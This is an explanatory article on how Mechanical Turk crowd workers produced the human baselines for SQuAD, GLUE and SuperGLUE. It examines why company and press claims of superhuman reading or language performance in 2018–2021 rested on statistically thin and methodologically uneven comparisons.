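# Amazon Mechanical Turk human baselines and claims that AI surpassed human performance

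## How crowd workers come to supply a benchmark's human score

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers that researchers use to compare models. Developers train a model on one part of the data, the training set, and report its score on another, the test set. The benchmark's owners often keep the test answers private so that nobody can train on them, and they rank the scores on a public leaderboard. Many leaderboards also list a score for people, called the human baseline. Since 2018, companies and newspapers have reported several times that a model beat this baseline and so surpassed human performance. On some of the best-known benchmarks, the baseline came from crowd workers, who do short jobs online for a small fee, often through a marketplace called Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

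*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) is a typical case. It combines eight English-language tasks into a single score, the plain average of the eight. The human score on the leaderboard is 89.8.

The human score of 89.8 is an average across eight tasks, with results from different groups of people. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced the source of each task's score in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* For four of the tasks, Wang and colleagues hired MTurk workers to answer 100 test questions per task. The other four scores came from earlier papers. One used 2,257 MTurk workers, another used a crowd from a smaller platform called Hybrid, the third used four native speakers, and the last used a few annotators who judged word meanings without a list of senses to consult.

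Benchmark builders wanted a human score so they could estimate headroom, the gap between human and model performance. If people score 87 and the best model scores 84, little headroom remains, and somebody should build a harder test. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured people on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, for this purpose and called its own figure "conservative". A rough figure is good enough for estimating headroom, but it is a much weaker basis for claiming that machines have overtaken people.

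### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon opened MTurk in 2005. According to IEEE Spectrum, it grew out of an internal system for farming out work that was easy for people but hard to automate, and Jeff Bezos decided to sell that system to other companies. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" that, according to Amazon, had a chess master hidden inside.

A customer, whom Amazon called a requester, divided a job into Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs. One HIT might be a paragraph with a question under it. The requester set the reward and chose how many workers should do each HIT. Amazon charged a fee of 20% of the reward, and its *Pricing* page listed a further 20% for HITs that went to ten or more workers. The requester then either approved each submitted answer and paid for it, or rejected it and paid nothing.

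By default, any active worker could take any HIT. Requesters could filter workers by country, number of HITs completed, or approval rate. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* gives a 95% approval rate as an example. Requesters could also pay more for "Masters", workers whom Amazon had selected for good results over thousands of HITs, or set their own qualification test. A test on the actual task was much better evidence of a worker's ability to do it than an approval rate, which showed only that requesters had accepted the worker's earlier answers, possibly on unrelated tasks. Amazon also counted anyone with fewer than 100 submissions as having a 100% approval rate, so newcomers passed that filter automatically.

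The best data on pay come from a browser plugin that workers installed to track their earnings. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used it to follow 2,676 workers through 3.8 million HITs between 2014 and early 2017. The median worker made about $2 an hour, and only 4% made more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but workers typically earned less because low-paying requesters posted far more work, and because workers spent unpaid time searching for HITs, doing HITs that requesters rejected, and starting HITs they never submitted.

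Some people did this work full-time. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes turning to MTurk in 2015, when illness made working from home necessary, and later organizing workers against mass rejections and account suspensions by faulty algorithms. A rejection cost a worker the fee and lowered the approval rate that gave access to later work.

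Researchers liked MTurk because it was cheap, fast and available at any hour. On Amazon's page for the service, Michael Schmitz of the Allen Institute for AI said that the institute needed people's annotations both "to train new systems and measure our progress". Using crowd workers also made scientific sense, because Wang and colleagues chose tasks that most college-educated English speakers should be able to solve, and an ordinary literate adult is a reasonable standard of comparison for such tasks.

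Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026), after barring new customers on July 30, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reported. The marketplace had been losing ground for years to firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, according to a worker-organizer quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), and by 2023 many of its workers were using AI models to do their tasks. The old baselines are still on the leaderboards, but researchers can no longer rerun them on Mechanical Turk.

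### The choices that fix the score

Two teams could give the same test to people and come back with scores ten points apart, without either doing anything improper.

A benchmark's human score can depend on who is recruited. CoLA, one of the GLUE tasks, consists of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers scored 66.4 on it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement with the stored answers. Linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. Some of that gap could be luck, since the students judged only 200 sentences, but one would expect linguistics students to score higher.

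Researchers can also filter their crowd workers. To get cleaner data, the commonsense test *SWAG* (2018) admitted only the best scorers from a screening HIT, later dropped anyone who fell below 55% on a measure of agreement with the stored endings, and paid small bonuses for accuracy. Filtering a baseline panel the same way raises the human score almost by construction, because the workers who remain are the ones who agree with the answer key. A less selective method is to catch only workers who have stopped reading. *GAIN* (2026), a test of when to follow a rule and when to depart from it, included dummy scenarios that told workers which option to pick.

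Training workers matters most when a task has conventions that nobody could guess. Nangia and Bowman gave each worker brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task. One task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and the models had 364,000 training examples for it. Nangia and Bowman found it hard even to write instructions that matched the dataset's answers. More practice would probably have raised the workers' score on this task, though it would help less on a task with complete instructions.

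Paying by the question rewards speed. A worker who gets 10 cents a question earns $12 an hour at 30 seconds each and $6 an hour at a minute each, so rereading the paragraph lowers their hourly pay. Bonuses for accuracy encourage workers to take more care. The platform's median of $2 an hour is a poor guide to what benchmark teams paid. Within SuperGLUE alone, the rate ran from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, a news-reading task, to $23.75 on the tasks that Wang and colleagues ran themselves. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the $3.60 rate may help explain why models beat people on ReCoRD. That is plausible but unproven, because the tasks also differ in difficulty and in their workers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of pay.

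#### One answer or a vote

Suppose that five workers answer a two-way question, that each is right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 ≈ 0.942

If five workers each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their errors independently, the majority will be right on 94.2% of questions. The human scores on GLUE and much of SuperGLUE come from five-worker votes of this kind, whereas the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, used a single worker's answer.

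Real mistakes are not independent, which can reduce or eliminate the benefit of voting. Suppose everyone gets one question in ten wrong, because the wording misleads or the stored answer is wrong, and each worker is right eight times in nine on the rest. The individual average is still 80%, but the vote now reaches only 89%. If everyone instead gets one question in five wrong and all the others right, the vote scores exactly 80%, no better than the individual average. Voting can even lower the score: on a question that each worker has only a 40% chance of getting right, a panel of five has a 32% chance. A vote corrects careless slips, because different workers make them on different questions, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that the whole panel shares.

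#### How many questions people see

Testing people is slow and costs money, so teams often use only a sample of the benchmark's questions. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 84% to 96%. With 500 questions, it narrows to about 87% to 93%.

A small sample does not bias the human score, but it makes the score too imprecise to establish a narrow win. BoolQ, one of SuperGLUE's tasks, consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The MTurk panel scored 89.0 on 100 of them, about 3% of the test set. The five models that led the leaderboard when Declerck and colleagues wrote had answered the whole test set and scored between 90.5 and 92.4. All five scores fall within the panel's interval, which runs from about 83 to 95. Even that interval is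 too narrow, because it accounts only for the choice of questions, and the score would also vary with the choice of workers. People can be tested on every item if someone pays for it. For *GAIN*, seven workers judged each of the 1,200 scenarios, making 8,400 decisions in all.

#### Who marks the answers

Every score measures agreement with the benchmark's stored answers (the "ground truth"), some of which are wrong. Declerck and colleagues found an example in MultiRC, a SuperGLUE reading task. For a question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" counts as true but "The object's mass" counts as false, so a careful reader has to lose a point. People scored 81.8 on MultiRC, and the best of the five leading models scored 89.6. Declerck and colleagues suggest the undisclosed pay as one possible reason for the low human score. Wrong stored answers could also account for some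 of it, but the published scores are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

Some questions have no clear answer. In WiC, another SuperGLUE task, the test-taker decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 participants, and most participants disagreed with the answer key on three of them. One item paired "Fall asleep" with "She fell to pieces after she lost her work". According to the key, "fall" has the same meaning in both, but 17 of the 24 people who answered said the meanings were different. Six items are too few to estimate the dataset's error rate, but they show how attentive people can lose points. Flaws like these mostly lower the human score. They may hurt a model less, because a model trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn that source's patterns,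 including the odd ones.

### Which human

The "human" score on a leaderboard can therefore be the accuracy of a typical crowd worker or that of a panel's vote, which may be more accurate than any of its members. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), a commonsense test, used the first kind, averaging the accuracy of three workers on 400 questions. In the first voting example above, a model that scored 90% would be well ahead of the typical worker but behind the vote, even though both baselines would come from the same five people.

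Human performance can also mean the performance of a trained expert. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting how experiments in the natural sciences turn out, took its baseline from a group in which 74.4% hold doctorates and matched people to questions in their own fields. Human performance can also mean the best that any person could do, given time, knowledge and a reason to try. Nobody can measure that directly, but some teams get closer than others. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, hired 24 people with directly relevant research experience, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline.

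In the famous contests between people and machines, the machines faced champions. IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, in 1997, and IBM's Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in 2011. Declerck and colleagues contrast those matches with language benchmarks, whose builders often estimated the human level "naively or vaguely". The champions had practised for years and badly wanted to win. A crowd worker going through dozens of paragraphs in an afternoon may not have had the same practice or motivation.

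Champions are not always the right comparison, though. Someone who wants to know whether a model can sort customer emails as well as the office staff do should compare it with the office staff. Readers therefore need to know which people a human score describes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for testers to report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and under what conditions they worked. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure used for the model, the standard also calls for testers to explain why they chose it.

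## SQuAD: the human reading score that Alibaba and Microsoft passed in 2018

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, is a reading test. Each question comes with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the reader answers by highlighting words in that paragraph. For example, the stored answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", from a paragraph that contains the phrase "falls under gravity". Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) wanted a dataset big enough to train models that need a lot of data, so they paid crowd workers to write 107,785 questions on 536 articles.

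The team hired workers through Daemo, a crowdsourcing platform that ran on top of MTurk, and admitted only those in the United States or Canada with at least 1,000 completed HITs and a 97% approval rate. One worker read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. At least two more workers then answered each question in the private test set and in the public "development" set, which developers use to check their progress. Each of these questions therefore had at least three stored answers, and the human score comes from comparing those answers with one another.

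The pay for answering was $9 an hour, and the suggested pace was five questions in two minutes, including reading time, or 24 seconds and about 6 cents a question. That was good pay by MTurk's standards, and workers could go slower than the suggested pace. But if the team calculated payments from that pace, a worker who took twice as long earned $4.50 an hour.

### Scoring a highlighted phrase

Exact match (EM) gives a point only if the highlighted words are identical to a stored answer, apart from punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a question for which one person highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the shorter phrase is the answer being scored and the longer one is the stored answer. The stored answer has four words once "the" is removed.

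- Precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the key, is 2/2 = 1.
- Recall, the share of the key's words that are in the answer, is 2/4 = 0.5.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

EM is 0. Both people understood the paragraph, and one of them gets no exact-match credit for it.

According to Rajpurkar and colleagues, most of the mismatches between workers were like this one, and few were real disagreements. Their breakdown by type of answer fits that account. On the development set, people scored an F1 of 95.4 when the answer was a person's name and 93.9 when it was a date, but only 84.5 for clauses and 82.4 for verb phrases. Everyone agrees where a name ends. (Clauses may also be harder to find, so the breakdown isn't proof.)

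Sometimes two sensible answers share no words. *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building", so the first worker scored zero on both measures. *RACE* (2017), which introduced a reading test built from exam questions, had already warned that highlighting a span "may not be intuitive even for humans".

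The scoring also treated people and models differently. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of the stored answers. To score people, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second stored answer as the human's and compared it with the rest. With three stored answers, the model has three chances to match and the human has two. *MeeQA* (2023), which introduced a question-answering test on meeting transcripts, calls the resulting human and model scores "not comparable". To correct for this, it scores the model against every subset that leaves out one stored answer and averages the results, as two earlier tests had done.

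An extra stored answer can matter a lot. Take a question like the monsoon one, and suppose that 60% of readers highlight the short phrase and 40% the long one. The chance that a reader exactly matches at least one of two others is

0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.504 + 0.256 = 0.76

With three others to match, it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.4³) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6³) = 0.562 + 0.314 ≈ 0.88

A program that behaved exactly like a crowd worker would therefore beat the crowd worker by about 12 points on such questions. The extra answer changes nothing when everybody highlights the same words, so the effect across the whole test was smaller, but it always favoured the model. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) reports that F1 depends heavily on the number of stored answers, and that both F1 and EM badly understate the quality of answers as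 judged by human raters.

### The human score that rose by five points

In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues reported a human score of 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set of version 1.0. The leaderboard for version 1.1, which companies competed on, lists a human score of 82.304 EM and 91.221 F1. Neither the 2016 paper nor its 2018 successor explains the increase.

Data cleaning is a plausible explanation for the 4.4-point rise in human F1 in version 1.1, though the evidence is circumstantial. The best evidence comes from *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), for which Miller, Krauth and colleagues rebuilt the test with the original team's code. They report that the cleaning for version 1.1 made the spacing in answers consistent, removed malformed answers, and dropped articles that ended up with fewer than two questions per paragraph on average. This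 should help the human score more than the models' scores, because the second stored answer is scored as the human's. If that answer is garbled, the human loses the point, but a model can still match one of the others. In 2016, one of the leading models scored about the same on both versions.

In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) used a different method to measure human performance on a sample of 1,000 SQuAD development questions and got an F1 of 80.7, much lower than the Stanford team's 90.5. By the end of 2016, the human score on SQuAD had changed by several points when the data was cleaned and by about ten when the method of measurement changed, whereas the companies' margins in 2018 were a fraction of one point.

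### January 2018

Microsoft submitted a model on January 3, 2018, and Alibaba on January 5. Both models passed the human EM score. A joint laboratory of Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company iFLYTEK followed on January 22. The first three columns below come from Stanford University's leaderboard, and the last is calculated from them.

| | EM | F1 | Average F1 on answers that were not exact |
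|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 82.304 | 91.221 | 0.50 |
| Microsoft | 82.650 | 88.493 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba | 82.440 | 88.607 | 0.35 |

Microsoft announced that its researchers had reached "the human parity milestone". In *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, the company's chief scientist for language processing, Luo Si, hailed "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". The press went further, with Fortune's headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) making a claim about the reader. The story, from Bloomberg, relayed Alibaba's statement that a machine had outdone "a real person" for the first time in such a contest.

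The human score pools single answers from workers who each did an article at a time, so no one person had taken the whole test. The models answered the 9,533 questions in the test set, not the "more than 100,000 questions" Fortune reported, most of which were training data. Alibaba's lead of 0.136 points is 13 questions, and Microsoft's lead of 0.346 points is 33. Suppose that on one question in twenty, about 477 in all, only the model or only the worker was right. If each was equally likely to be right on those questions, the margin would typically swing by √477 ≈ 22 questions either way. Alibaba's lead is well under 22 questions, and Microsoft's is only one and a half times that number.

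Both models still trailed the human F1 score by more than two and a half points. The companies' announcements gave only the EM figures. An exact match earns an F1 of 1, so the difference between F1 and EM is partial credit for inexact answers. The workers averaged (91.221 − 82.304) / (100 − 82.304) = 0.50 per inexact answer, against about a third for the models, so the workers' inexact answers tended to be closer to the answer key. This would be expected if people mostly disagreed about where a phrase ends while the models more often picked the wrong phrase.

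The leaderboard also labels both winning entries from January 2018 as ensembles, which combine several models' outputs into one answer, while the human score used one worker's answer per question. Microsoft's single model scored 79.901 EM and Alibaba's 80.436, both below the human score. Combining outputs helps models for much the same reason that a majority vote helps crowd workers.

### The replies

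Microsoft's announcement was more careful further down, where Ming Zhou, assistant managing director of Microsoft Research Asia, said that people were still much better than machines at understanding the complexity and nuance of language. Yoav Goldberg, a computer science lecturer at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, objected to the comparison itself. Full Fact quoted him as saying that the test's makers had measured people "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities".

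Goldberg was right about how weak the measurement was, but the Stanford team had invited the comparison. Their 2016 abstract compares the human F1 of 86.8 with their own model's 51.0 to show room for progress, and the top row of the leaderboard reads "Human Performance". A company whose model ranked above that row could reasonably say it had beaten the listed score. Claiming that the model had beaten humans was a leap. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, by Tedeschi and colleagues, later criticized the same leap on other language benchmarks.

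Most of the critics objected more to the task than to the baseline. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote, in a tweet reproduced by The Next Web, that the test showed machines "can highlight relevant passages in text, not that they understand those passages". Stephen Merity, who worked on language AI at Salesforce, called the result an "amazing achievement" but said in a Valley News story that calling it superhuman was "madness". He pointed out that every paragraph was guaranteed to contain the answer, so the model never had to detect a question it couldn't answer. Percy Liang, one of the test's makers, said that even elementary-school reading exercises were harder. A better human baseline would not have answered these objections, because if a test only requires finding a phrase, the human score measures only that skill.

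Full Fact checked CNN's claim that computers "are getting better than humans at reading" and concluded, "They're not." It contrasted the 6 cents workers were paid per answer with the million-dollar prize in the *Jeopardy!* match against IBM's Watson. Pay probably affected how hard people tried, but nobody paid a second group of workers more to answer the same SQuAD questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

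### SQuAD 2.0 and the majority vote

Later in 2018, SQuAD's makers addressed both complaints. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 questions for which the paragraph contains a plausible wrong answer but no correct one. The reader has to highlight an answer or mark the question as unanswerable. A system that had scored 85.8 F1 on version 1.1 scored 66.3 on the new test.

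Rajpurkar and colleagues also measured human performance again. They suggested that workers spend one minute per question instead of 24 seconds, and paid $10.50 an hour, or 17.5 cents a question instead of 6. They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote, breaking ties in favour of answering over abstaining and of shorter answers over longer ones. The new human score was 86.8 EM and 89.5 F1. They conceded that the old single-worker method had probably led the 2016 team to "underestimate human accuracy", but the old score stayed on the version 1.1 leaderboard.

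The better conditions may not explain all of the rise in EM from 82.3 to 86.8, because the test had changed too. Nearly half of the new test questions have no answer, so people can't disagree about where the answer starts and ends. Marking such a question as unanswerable earns full credit, and any other response earns none. That alone would bring EM and F1 closer together. Careful readers could also now lose points on questions wrongly labeled unanswerable. When the team inspected 100 questions with that label, 7 turned out to have answers. If that rate holds across the test, a perfect reader would lose about 3.4 points (7% of the 48.9% of questions that have no stored answer), and taking a vote among readers would not recover them.

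Models passed both human F1 scores soon afterwards. On version 1.1, a Microsoft ensemble reached 91.677 on September 26, 2018, against the human score of 91.221. On SQuAD 2.0, an ensemble from the Harbin–iFLYTEK laboratory reached 89.474 on March 20, 2019, against 89.452. The second lead, 0.022 points, is equivalent to about two questions out of 8,862. By the summer of 2021, the best entries scored 95.7 on version 1.1 and 93.2 on SQuAD 2.0.

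*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a widely read yearly survey of the field, charted AI systems passing the human benchmark on SQuAD but wrongly described that benchmark as the result of people answering "multiple-choice questions". SQuAD has never offered choices, and readers instead highlight the answer in a passage. The error matters because a score of 82% on a multiple-choice test means the reader picked the wrong option 18% of the time, whereas many of the SQuAD answers marked wrong were right but included an extra word.

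### Researchers take the test

Miller and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that MTurk answers made "a compelling human baseline". The workers didn't know how much detail SQuAD's answers usually include, and nobody told them how they were doing. So the graduate students and postdocs among Miller and colleagues took the test. Each first answered 500 practice questions from the training set and compared their answers with the stored ones. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the original development set, using the same interface as the workers.

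The researchers averaged an F1 of 95.1, nearly four points above the crowd workers' 91.2. The best model in their study, XLNet (2019), from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, also scored 95.1, though on the private test set. Alibaba's 88.6 in January 2018 was 6.5 points below the researchers' score.

Miller and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens when the text changes. They had MTurk workers write and answer questions about new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, using nearly the same procedure as in 2016. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard answered every question. The table shows how many F1 points each lost compared with the original test. BERT is a Google language model from 2018.

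| New text | Researchers | Average model | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| *New York Times* | 0.1 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Reddit | 2.9 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 3.0 | 17.4 | 11.9 |

On new Wikipedia articles, the best models still did about as well as people, with XLNet scoring 92.3 and the researchers 92.4. This is good evidence that the models had not merely adapted to the old test questions. On Amazon reviews, XLNet scored 81.7 and the researchers 92.1. Other models were trained on five more question-answering datasets as well as SQuAD. The best of these beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon text but still scored well below the researchers.

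The four-point advantage over the crowd is hard to interpret because the two groups worked under such different conditions. The researchers had more education than a typical worker, a stake in the result because it was for their paper, and 500 questions of practice with feedback. Their scoring was probably also easier. Their answers were not among the stored ones, so none had to be held out, and they could match any stored answer, as models can. The set of questions may also have helped, since crowd workers in 2016 scored 3.7 F1 points higher on the development set than on the test set. The result shows that people can score above 91.2 on SQuAD, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from pay or pace, and a handful of Berkeley researchers don't represent the average reader.

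The comparison across kinds of text is more reliable. The same people answered all five sets with the same practice, so practice can't explain why they lost 3 points on product reviews while the average model lost 17. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers had been reading reviews and Reddit posts for years, while most of the models had been trained to answer questions only on Wikipedia. But that is also a reason to doubt the 2018 headlines, since people who can read an encyclopedia can usually read other kinds of text too. The finding applies to models from 2016 to 2020, not to the much more capable ones that followed.

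## GLUE and SuperGLUE: crowd baselines built as targets for language models

In April 2018, Sam Bowman of New York University and colleagues introduced GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English-language tasks with a single average score out of 100. The best systems scored no more than 69 at first, but Google's BERT reached 80.5 that October, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* GLUE had no human score to show how much room for improvement was left until Bowman and his colleague Nikita Nangia added one in February 2019.

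### Twenty examples, then a vote

Nangia and Bowman hired their workers through Hybrid rather than MTurk. For each task, a worker first labeled 20 training examples and could check the right answers. Anyone who got 65% right could go on, which was easy because workers could change their answers after seeing the right ones. Training paid $7.60 an hour on average, and the real task paid about $17 an hour. Five workers then labeled each of 500 random test questions per task (145 on the smallest task), and their majority answer counted as the human answer.

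Crowd workers scored 87.1 on GLUE. The best model on May 24, 2019, BigBird, which was derived from BERT, scored 83.9. The workers' entire 3.2-point lead came from one task, WNLI, in which the reader works out what a pronoun refers to. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a ball crashes through a table "because it was made of styrofoam", so "it" must be the table. Workers scored 95.9 on WNLI and BigBird scored 65.1, the same as a program that always gives the most common answer. On the other eight tasks, BigBird was already slightly ahead, averaging 86.2 to the workers' 85.9.

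### Why people lost on Quora questions

BigBird beat the workers on three tasks. Its largest lead was on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. BigBird matched 89.6% of the stored labels on that task, compared with 80.4% for the workers.

A newcomer could not easily guess the rule behind those labels. According to the labels, "How do you prepare for a job interview?" means the same as "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" But a question about countries that offer free education to Indian students does not mean the same as one about European countries that offer them mostly free university education. Both labels are defensible, but "first" narrows the question in one pair much as "European" does in the other. The workers had 20 examples to learn the rule from, while the models had 364,000.

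Nangia and Bowman tested how much the extra data mattered by training BERT on less of it. BERT still outscored the workers when trained on 5,000 Quora examples, with 82.2%, but fell below them when trained on 1,000, with 77.8%. It therefore needed thousands of labeled examples to match people who had seen 20. It is unknown how well people would do after 1,000 examples, though they would probably improve.

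A second check used only the questions on which all five workers agreed. Nangia and Bowman reasoned that this would remove both hard questions and questions that the instructions left unclear. Removing hard questions should help people and BERT alike, but removing unclear ones should mostly help people, because BERT had learned the labeling habits from data. On the remaining questions, the human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5, widening the human lead from 6.6 points to 10.2.

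The result is consistent with vague rules lowering human scores, but the method favours people. When workers disagree on a question, at least one of them is wrong, so removing those questions removes many of the human errors. The human lead would probably have grown somewhat even with perfect instructions. On the Quora pairs, BERT stayed ahead of the workers, 92.5% to 89.4%, even on questions where all five agreed.

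### A conservative estimate, and the crossing of July 2019

Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative because their workers were non-experts with little training, and they expected other people to do better. They cited the grammar task, where linguistics students had beaten the crowd by about five points. The crowd beat BigBird by only one point on that task, so the students would have beaten it by almost six. A conservative estimate can therefore show that a model has room to improve, but not that it matches well-prepared people.

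Models beat the human score within a few months. Quanta Magazine reported that a Microsoft system based on BERT was the first to do so. By early July 2019, XLNet had reached 88.4 and outscored people on four of the nine tasks. The best model's average had risen by 4.5 points since May. Much of that rise came from WNLI, where researchers had found a way to generate extra training data that raised models' scores from 65.1 to 90.4. A gain of that size on one task adds (90.4 − 65.1) / 9 ≈ 2.8 points to the average.

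GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts chose to test particular features of language, such as double negation. The best models had passed the crowd's average on GLUE's main tasks, but on the diagnostic set they scored 0.42 on a correlation scale, according to Wang and colleagues, while expert annotators had scored 0.80.

Some models also relied on quirks in the data. On a test of choosing the unstated premise of an argument, untrained people average 80 and BERT scored 77, according to Quanta Magazine. Two researchers in Taiwan noticed that picking the premise containing "not" was right 61% of the time. When they removed such cues, BERT's score fell to 53, about what guessing would get. Bowman agreed that GLUE's data offered "lots of shortcuts", but he thought the model had still "really learned something substantial about language".

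### How SuperGLUE's makers chose its tasks

Bowman's group built SuperGLUE in 2019 because models had little room left to improve on GLUE. Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. They tested the suitable ones on BERT and on people, then dropped tasks that people found too hard without long training or that BERT already did too well. Some of the dropped tasks appear below, with scores in accuracy or F1.

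| Dropped task | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same | 84 | 91.9 |
| Spotting insincere questions on Quora | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 94.9 | 91.0 |
| Deciding whether a category fits a word or phrase | 60.2 | 55.0 |
| Judging whether a search query is a well-formed question | 88.4 | 82.3 |

On the eight remaining tasks, people scored 89.8 and the best BERT system scored 71.5. People led on all eight, partly because Wang and colleagues had removed the tasks on which people didn't lead by much. Selecting tasks this way was sensible for building a target for future models, but it made the 18-point gap unrepresentative of how people and models compared at language in 2019.

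MTurk workers earned an estimated $23.75 an hour on the four tasks Wang and colleagues ran themselves, according to TurkerView, a site where workers review the people who hire them. Workers practised on up to 30 examples and checked their answers. Only those who did at least five and scored at or above the median could continue, a much stricter filter than GLUE's 65%. Five of them then voted on each question, and they answered the whole test for WSC, the pronoun task. The baseline is therefore the combined judgment of the better half of the workers, who scored 100 on both WSC and COPA, a task about causes and effects.

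The choice of questions also helped the workers somewhat. CommitmentBank (CB), a task about whether a speaker believes something, includes only texts on which earlier annotators mostly agreed. The workers scored 95.8 on it, and they would probably have scored lower on the texts left out.

### January 2021

Google Research's *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5*, from February 2020, announced a "near-human score" on SuperGLUE. On January 6, 2021, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score of 89.8, with 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for an ensemble. According to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, a Google model called T5 + Meena had also passed the human score, but Google had not yet explained how.

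Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI" and wrote in its headline that DeBERTa "surpasses human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark". The headline named the benchmark, so its claim was narrower than Alibaba's 2018 claim about reading. Microsoft added that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can take on a new task with few or no examples.

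The margins were too small to show that the model was better even at these eight tasks. BoolQ counts for an eighth of the average, so its sampling error of about six points could by itself move the human average by about 0.75 points (6/8), more than the ensemble's lead of 0.5.

MultiRC had an even larger effect on the human average. In this reading task, each question has several possible answers, any number of which may be true. People scored an F1 of 81.8 on the individual answers, but they got every answer to a question right only 51.9% of the time. SuperGLUE averages the two figures, so MultiRC counts as 66.9 in the human average. Without it, the human average would be 93.1, though the models' averages would change too.

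Bowman told VentureBeat that there was "no reason to believe" SuperGLUE could detect much further progress.

### What Declerck and colleagues found in the baselines

By 2023, people ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's. Declerck and colleagues argued that the comparison was unfair to people, and that claims of superhuman performance therefore had no firm basis.

They first objected that people and models had answered different sets of questions. Models took the whole test, but on seven of the ten tasks, counting two diagnostic sets, people answered only a sample, from 3% of the questions on BoolQ to 40% on CB. The count of seven may be too low, because they list MultiRC as fully covered, while Wang and colleagues note that its human score came from a smaller version of the test set. Either way, the objection mostly weakens claims that a model beat people by a small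 margin.

The scoring also varied across tasks. Most used a vote, but the human score on WiC, the task about word meanings, is an average of individual scores, which ranged from 79 to 82. Nobody can work out what a vote would have scored without the individual answers, which Declerck and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders publish.

Declerck and colleagues' most striking examples are wrong labels. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the labeled answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "yes". In MultiRC, a passage about an art collector who died at 81 has "80 years old" marked true and "81" marked false. Some of their other complaints are weaker. They object to the answer "no" for whether you can have your phone in prison because the passage mentions only "most prisons", but most readers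 would surely say no. They found these cases by reading the data, mainly for tasks with suspiciously low human scores, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

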